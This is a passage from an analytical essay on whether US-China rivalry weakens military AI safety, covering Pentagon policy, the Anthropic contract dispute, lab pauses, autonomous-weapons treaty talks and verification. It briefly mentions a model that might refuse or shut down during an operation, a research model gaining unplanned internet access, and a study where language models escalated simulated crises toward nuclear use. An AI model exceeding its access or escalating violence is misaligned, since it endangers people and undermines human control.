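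Rivalry also cannot fully explain why American policy changed when it did. The Biden administration faced the same rivals and also wanted the United States to lead in AI, but it issued National Security Memorandum 25, which combined adoption with limits on use. On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The most obvious difference between the two periods is the administration, though Chinese models had also come much closer to American ones in the meantime.

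The new memorandum still includes safety requirements. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the American government, AI must be reliable, steerable and controllable, testing must be rigorous throughout, and commanders must remain responsible. How much these requirements restrain anyone depends on who does the testing.

### Fewer testers

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses for the Pentagon whether major weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Former officials told Defense One that the office's assessments might get worse but that safety might not suffer, because the army, navy and air force still test their own weapons.

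A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, reviewed the reorganisation. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) finds that it streamlined some processes but reduced the reorganised office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

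The staff cuts at the Pentagon's independent test office are a well-documented change in safety practice, but they are not specific to AI and came seven months before the AI strategy. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that Hegseth presented the cuts mainly as saving $300 million a year. He also said that redundant functions were affecting the Pentagon's ability to field the best systems quickly. A wish to stay ahead of China may lie behind that second reason, but cost-cutting and impatience with bureaucracy explain the decision at least as well.

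### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before deployment, unless one of several exemptions applies.

The directive has always been less strict than it sounds. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", and in 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review. These loopholes predate the recent rivalry, so it cannot have caused them.

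In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week later that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what would reduce the risk if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. The review had a 90-day timetable, so the Pentagon should have finished it in early September and may already be using a new text.

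Congress has moved in the other direction. It has passed a law requiring the Pentagon to notify its defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive and explain why, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. A Senate committee has also approved rules on autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons, though it does not explain what human judgement over them would involve. Lawmakers face the same rivals as Hegseth, so rivalry evidently doesn't lead to a single policy.

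Meanwhile, the organisation that would use such weapons is growing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later its leaders were still working out the basics, and an internal memo set deadlines for doing so (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could make testing more consistent or simply speed up purchases.

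### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

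Two courts have since reached different conclusions. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon could stop using Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). Lin struck down the designation under one law, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

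On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Until the court decides, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands.

Both sides based their arguments partly on reliability. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon feared that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation, which the appeals court's majority called "deeply sobering". Both could be right, since the same model may be too unreliable to choose targets and too likely to refuse an order. The June 2026 memorandum addresses the Pentagon's concern by requiring guarantees that no supplier can disable or alter a fielded system without the government's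 approval.

Any army would want that kind of control over its software, even without a race. Rivalry is an especially poor explanation for the Pentagon's harsh reaction. A military concerned only with China would be unlikely to cut off one of the strongest American developers, particularly when its own strategy requires the newest models within 30 days. Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, which suggests that politics played a large part. The Pentagon disputes this, and the appeals court rejected the retaliation claim in the case before it.

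The dispute has probably affected safety practice beyond Anthropic. Other developers have seen that keeping limits on military use can cost a company billions of dollars in business, by Anthropic's own estimate. That gives them a reason to drop such limits even if they aren't concerned about China.

### China as an argument against regulation

Rivalry affects civilian rules too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. The following month, OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year moratorium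 on state AI regulation said that the United States might lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May, but it never became law.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the argument rests on three assumptions:

- that a faster country gains a lasting lead;
- that regulation slows innovation down;
- that the resulting lead makes the country safer overall.

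He counters the first by pointing out that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two in 13 months and had hardly widened again by March 2026. Defenders of speed could answer that a lead of a few months matters more if AI soon accelerates AI research, and that better security would make American advances harder to copy.

His case against the second assumption is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards pushed carmakers towards better products. But much of the research he draws on about regulation and innovation concerns the environment, and an emissions standard specifies what companies must improve, whereas a safety review may only delay them. Private investors also put far more money into AI in the lightly regulated United States than in China, which regulates chatbots closely. That difference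 has many other causes, but it doesn't support the claim that investment follows regulation.

Abiri's most important argument, on the third assumption, is that removing safeguards would make disinformation, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AI more likely, and that these would harm the country that removed them. If a safeguard mainly protects Americans from American models, giving it up to beat China is unwise unless the extra speed is very valuable.

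Abiri also says the argument persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories. If he is right, rivalry is partly an excuse, and some deregulation that people blame on China would have happened anyway.

### Companies that loosen their rules and companies that pause

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Some depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework states that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

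Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This passes most of the test, because a written rule changed and the company gave rivalry as the reason. But Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies, so the decision is weak evidence that fear of China affects safety practice.

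In the autumn, however, both companies slowed down. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted this. Anthropic is also withholding new frontier models from general use until its filters against misuse improve.

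Restraint is therefore possible even for companies that compete with each other and with Chinese developers close behind. But these pauses required little sacrifice. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that its delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI lost 11 days, some of which it would have needed anyway to deal with the security problem.

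Both companies also have stronger AI models than the ones they sell. The race model predicts that a developer with a lead will give up some of it for safety, so the pauses don't contradict it. A pause long enough for a competitor to overtake the company would be a better test of restraint.

### Whether speed is the safer course

If a rival will go ahead regardless, slowing down may change only who gets the technology first. This is the main argument for speed, and it is a serious one. A government that tests its weapons for five years is no safer if a less careful enemy uses similar weapons against it after two. A country with a comfortable lead can also take more care later, when the technology is more dangerous, and its strength may deter an attack in the meantime.

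Ukraine is the strongest example. If it had waited to use its drones until it could be sure they would never attack the wrong target, it would have lost more soldiers and probably more territory, and more of its civilians would have come under the control of an army that bombards cities. Ukraine knew that its rival lacked restraint, because Russia had already invaded.

The argument is weaker in peacetime, when the security dilemma makes it hard to tell whether a rival is restraining itself. American officials can cite the PLA's short contracts as a reason to hurry, and Chinese officials can cite Hegseth's strategy. If both hurry as a result, both end up with less reliable weapons and neither gains a lasting lead.

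A lead also improves safety only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down. The companies' pauses are a modest example. The Pentagon claims to be ahead but still cites the race as a reason to go faster, so its reasoning would never justify caution. A government that meant to use its lead for safety could announce which tests it would reinstate once the lead reached a certain size.

Many of the precautions also cost little compared with the weapons. The Pentagon's test office was protecting the military from "undocumented shortfalls", and the planned saving of $300 million a year is about 0.03% of an American defence budget of roughly a trillion dollars. An army that finds a fault before a war may be better prepared than one that received the weapon six months earlier. The case for speed is therefore strongest when an enemy is already attacking and a weapon's faults show up quickly, and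 weakest for decision-support software, because its faults may stay hidden until a crisis.

### What experts expect

In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts rated the severity of competition between developers or states at 3.49 on a five-point scale, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They gave competition a 16.6% chance of catastrophe (confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%).

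The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition fell to 7%, while it stayed above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks and for four other risks. This suggests that the experts think competitive pressure is relatively easy to reduce. But Saeri and colleagues note that they left the measures vague, so each expert may have imagined a different policy, and that high initial ratings had more room to fall.

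The survey is not independent evidence that rivalry has already made anyone careless. It defined the risk as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the experts were judging how bad the effect would be, not whether it exists. They also saw one another's answers between the three rounds, which helps clear up misunderstandings but makes the final ratings less independent. When every participant could choose three main concerns from the whole list, competition was not among the top five.

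### How much to attribute to rivalry

The evidence is strongest for American policy. Hegseth gave officials the power to waive requirements and wrote that the race justifies more risk, so rivalry was at least part of his reason for shortening deadlines. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise is about as well documented, but the main pressure there came from commercial rivals. In both cases the evidence shows that rules and orders changed, but not yet that a particular weapon or model failed because someone skipped a test to stay ahead.

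Rivalry may have contributed to the cuts at the Pentagon's test office and the proposed moratorium on state laws, but the same officials had wanted less bureaucracy or regulation for other reasons. If they acted because of rivalry, they should restore some of the lost oversight if tension with China eases. If they don't, rivalry was probably an excuse.

The war explains Russian and Ukrainian safety practice better than a race in AI does. Each country would want drones that can cope with jamming even if the other had no AI, and Russia's disregard for Ukrainian civilians extends to weapons that don't use AI. Nobody outside the PLA can compare how it tests AI today with how it did five years ago, so there isn't enough evidence to judge whether rivalry has changed China's practice.

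## Agreements between rivals on human control

Two governments that cut precautions out of fear of each other could agree to keep some of them. To relieve the pressure to cut precautions, an agreement has to define the act it limits, give each side a way to check on the other, and ensure that cheating is slow or leaves the cheater worse off. Existing agreements on military AI loosely define the acts they limit and provide no way to check compliance.

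Armstrong and colleagues left agreements out of their race model, but a small extension shows how strict one would have to be. In the earlier example of two bitter enemies with the leader ahead by 0.3, the probability of disaster without an agreement is 70%. Suppose both sides make an unbreakable commitment to a minimum level of safety. If the leader takes full precautions, its rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.7 (1 − 0.3). A minimum slightly above 0.7 rules this out, so the leader can take full precautions and still win. If neither side were ahead, both would drop to the minimum.

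Governments can break their promises. But a rival gains nothing by cheating if the leading state discovers the breach early enough to cut its own precautions and keep its lead. Early detection can therefore replace punishment, which is useful because no one can force a nuclear power to pay a fine.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither account defined control or provided for inspections. The commitment was also narrower than the one the Biden administration made in its 2022 nuclear policy review, which was to keep a human involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. For example, China would still be complying with the 2024 statement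 if Xi ordered a nuclear strike because a program had falsely detected incoming American missiles.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which would cover a drone's choice of a truck as a target. But he then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would let the drone choose its own targets once a general had ordered an offensive.

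The difference matters a great deal, and no text settles it. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, but that could refer to chatbots as easily as to weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put it in writing.

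Under the narrower reading, the promise would require little change from either side. The PLA already insists that a commander makes the final decision, and no American general has asked for software that can start a war without human approval.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding "call to action". Russia did not take part. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number of countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not.

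The latest summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed its declaration of 20 principles. Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China declined. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

The leading military powers withdrew as the texts became more specific. The US withdrawal has another explanation, since the country had changed its government and, a month before the summit in Spain, adopted a military AI strategy that put speed first. A declaration that the leading military powers have not signed can still guide the armies of smaller countries, but it does not reassure those powers about one another.

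### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, which can add protocols on particular weapons. It has five, the last from 2003. The member states have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than ten years, but they decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

Votes in the UN General Assembly show more clearly where governments stand. In December 2024 the assembly passed a resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and the United States voted in favour. On 29 October 2026 the assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW to move on to negotiations. The United States and Israel joined those three countries in voting against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons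 treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The change of administration probably explains the American shift here too.

Fewer countries support a treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution, which asked only for "an instrument" that could be voluntary. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

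The CCW's expert group met in September 2026 to finish a report on autonomous weapons. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. The deleted passages would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. Some of the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon was rewriting at the time. The article appeared on the website of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which had reason to spread the story, but the original reporting was American and drew on documents and three informed people.

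The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Its committee chair, Elmer Schialer of Peru, had proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". At around two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for negotiations on "prohibitions and restrictions", though these no longer had to be binding. By half past three, the text no longer mentioned negotiations or "prohibitions and restrictions", and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

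Løvold wants a treaty and relies partly on informal remarks by delegates, including a report that the head of the Russian delegation had no permission from Moscow to accept any negotiations. But JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) confirms that an expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

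### What the four governments want

The United States argues that international law already governs warfare and that states need only guidelines. Before the conference, it proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia also says existing humanitarian law is enough. It argued in an earlier working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, as JURIST reports.

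This argument has some force. The law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever weapon is used. But courts punish people, and if nobody chose the target it may be unclear whom to punish. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* lists the commander who authorised the weapon, the soldier who configured its mission and the company that wrote its software as candidates.

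China favours a ban in principle but defines its object very narrowly. In a working paper submitted to the CCW in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its operation;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
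- it kills indiscriminately;
- it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

If a weapon must meet all five criteria to be unacceptable, hardly any army would want to buy one that does. A drone that picks its own targets would be acceptable as long as it had an off switch.

China abstained in the General Assembly vote of December 2024, and in October 2026 it was not among the five countries that voted against negotiations. It blames the United States for the wider failure of arms control. Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026) reports that the head of the Chinese delegation criticised American nuclear forces, missile defence and treaty withdrawals, but it does not mention AI.

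Ukraine supports voluntary principles but is reluctant to rule out autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine also abstained in December 2024, as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or Ukraine.

These countries' experience with landmines helps to explain their caution. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines came about outside the CCW, without Russia, China or the United States, because CCW members could not agree on a ban. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided to leave the treaty, and Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations, because Russia had never joined and they feared its army. Campaigners now want to take autonomous weapons to another forum too, as Future of Life Institute's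 *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for in its subtitle. A treaty made outside the CCW could be stricter and might shame some countries that don't join, but it could lose the members most afraid of an attack.

### Two drones that look alike

Suppose two drones have the same camera, computer and radio. The first marks possible targets on the operator's screen and attacks only after the operator has selected one. The second does the same, but if it receives no answer within five seconds, it attacks whatever it rates most likely to be a tank. The difference may be a single software setting. An inspector who took both drones apart would find identical parts, and a witness to an attack couldn't tell whether an operator had selected the target.

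The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was an unusually easy case, because it had no antenna and its code was not encrypted.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem of inspecting military AI with one that nuclear inspectors faced. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off, without opening the missile or learning how the warheads worked. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, know of no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers have made some progress in working out what happens inside neural networks, but not enough to produce evidence that all experts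 would accept.

### Proposed checks and their gaps

The simplest check is on hardware. States could require every attack drone that recognises targets to have a working radio link, so that a person could approve or stop the attack. An inspector could see the antenna, but seeing it wouldn't prove that anyone uses the link, and Russia and Ukraine want autonomy because links fail under jamming. A ban on the onboard computer would be easier to check, but it would also rule out target lock and navigation without satellites, which both armies depend on.

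Inspectors could instead check the software. Each side would submit an approved program, and a chip in the drone would calculate a digital fingerprint of the installed program. Phones and servers already do something similar. A matching fingerprint would confirm that the installed program is the approved one, but someone would still have to establish what that program does. An enemy allowed to study it would learn how to fool it. An army could also install another version soon after the inspectors left. And Russia is unlikely to trust a fingerprint from an American chip, or the United States one from a Chinese chip.

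*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes another way to verify human control, without inspecting the weapon. An army would keep a secret record of each attack, including the sensor data and the operator's commands, and immediately deposit the record's digital fingerprint with an international body. If someone later accused the army of letting a machine choose the target, it could hand over the record, and investigators could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the record since.

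This is the most promising of the three checks, because it protects secrets and allows for software that keeps changing. But it shows only that a record has not changed, not that it was true. A state could fabricate the operator's command before depositing the fingerprint, or omit an attack. The record also reveals little about the quality of the decision. An operator who approves 200 targets an hour is technically in control but has 18 seconds for each.

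States could also limit what the weapons do, which outsiders can sometimes observe. Edwards reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Investigators could examine the wreckage and the victims only after an attack, and they might still be unable to tell whether the software had been aiming at a person or at a nearby car.

Another problem is that AI may advance considerably while diplomats negotiate, as Fujimoto and Benz note. They add that private companies lead in AI and that it needs less conspicuous facilities than nuclear weapons. The CCW's experts have until the end of 2028, by which time a rule about today's radio links could be obsolete. A rule about human decisions would probably last longer, although it is harder to check.

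### Why nuclear command is an easier subject

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons covers a few decisions by a few people, whereas a similar promise about drones would have to cover the thousands that armies launch each month. It is also fairly clear what it means for a person to order a nuclear strike. Keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons is only a small military disadvantage, because a president who takes several minutes to decide can still retaliate if enough weapons survive the first attack. The disadvantage is greater with drones, because an operator who has lost the link to a drone cannot use it to attack.

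Checking is no easier, however, because states guard their nuclear command software more closely than almost anything else, and no government would let a rival examine it. The promise is credible mainly because each side has its own reasons to keep it. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear options. Those models are now old, and a simulation is weak evidence of how a military system would behave, but no leader would want to take that risk for a small gain in speed.

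A state that doubts its leaders would survive a first strike has more to gain from automation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system intended to send launch orders even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Public accounts suggest that a crew in a bunker would still make the final decision. Russia was not a party to the 2024 statement.

The biggest gap in the 2024 statement is that it does not cover the warnings that inform a leader's decision. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. The statement would not prevent a country from replacing Petrov with a program, as long as a human leader acted on its warning. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's plan to use AI to link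 its forces includes connections to nuclear command. This could give a president better information, but also make a false warning look more convincing.

### Whether unverified promises help

Defenders of unverified statements say that such statements prepare governments for a crisis. If an American unmanned boat fired on a Chinese patrol ship because of a software fault, China would have to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. An American explanation would be more believable if the two navies had already agreed on how such boats should behave and whom to call after an accident. In September 2026 the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel only works if both sides use it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States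 shot down a Chinese balloon.

A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent. It set rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing one another, and their navies met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement had no inspectors, but captains could see whether the other side was complying. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft. It would suit AI fairly well because it would regulate how a machine behaves near others rather than its code.

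Shared standards can help even without a rival's cooperation. For example, an officer who wants to test a weapon for longer can cite the president's public promise. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute favours pragmatic dialogue. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits because governments are still working out what they want from military AI.

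Sceptics argue that an agreement nobody can verify restrains only the states that keep their word. Their best example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, as the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons because it had concluded that it didn't need them, so the Soviet cheating did it little military harm.

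Giving up autonomous drones, by contrast, would put a country at a serious military disadvantage. If Ukraine promised to keep an operator in control of every attack and Russia secretly did not, Ukraine would lose drones to jamming that Russian drones could fly through. Ukrainian commanders would have good reason to break the promise as soon as they suspected Russia of cheating, and they might suspect it even if Russia was complying. An unverified promise about nuclear command is more likely to last despite such suspicions, since a country that keeps a human in charge of its missiles is hardly worse off if its rival does not.
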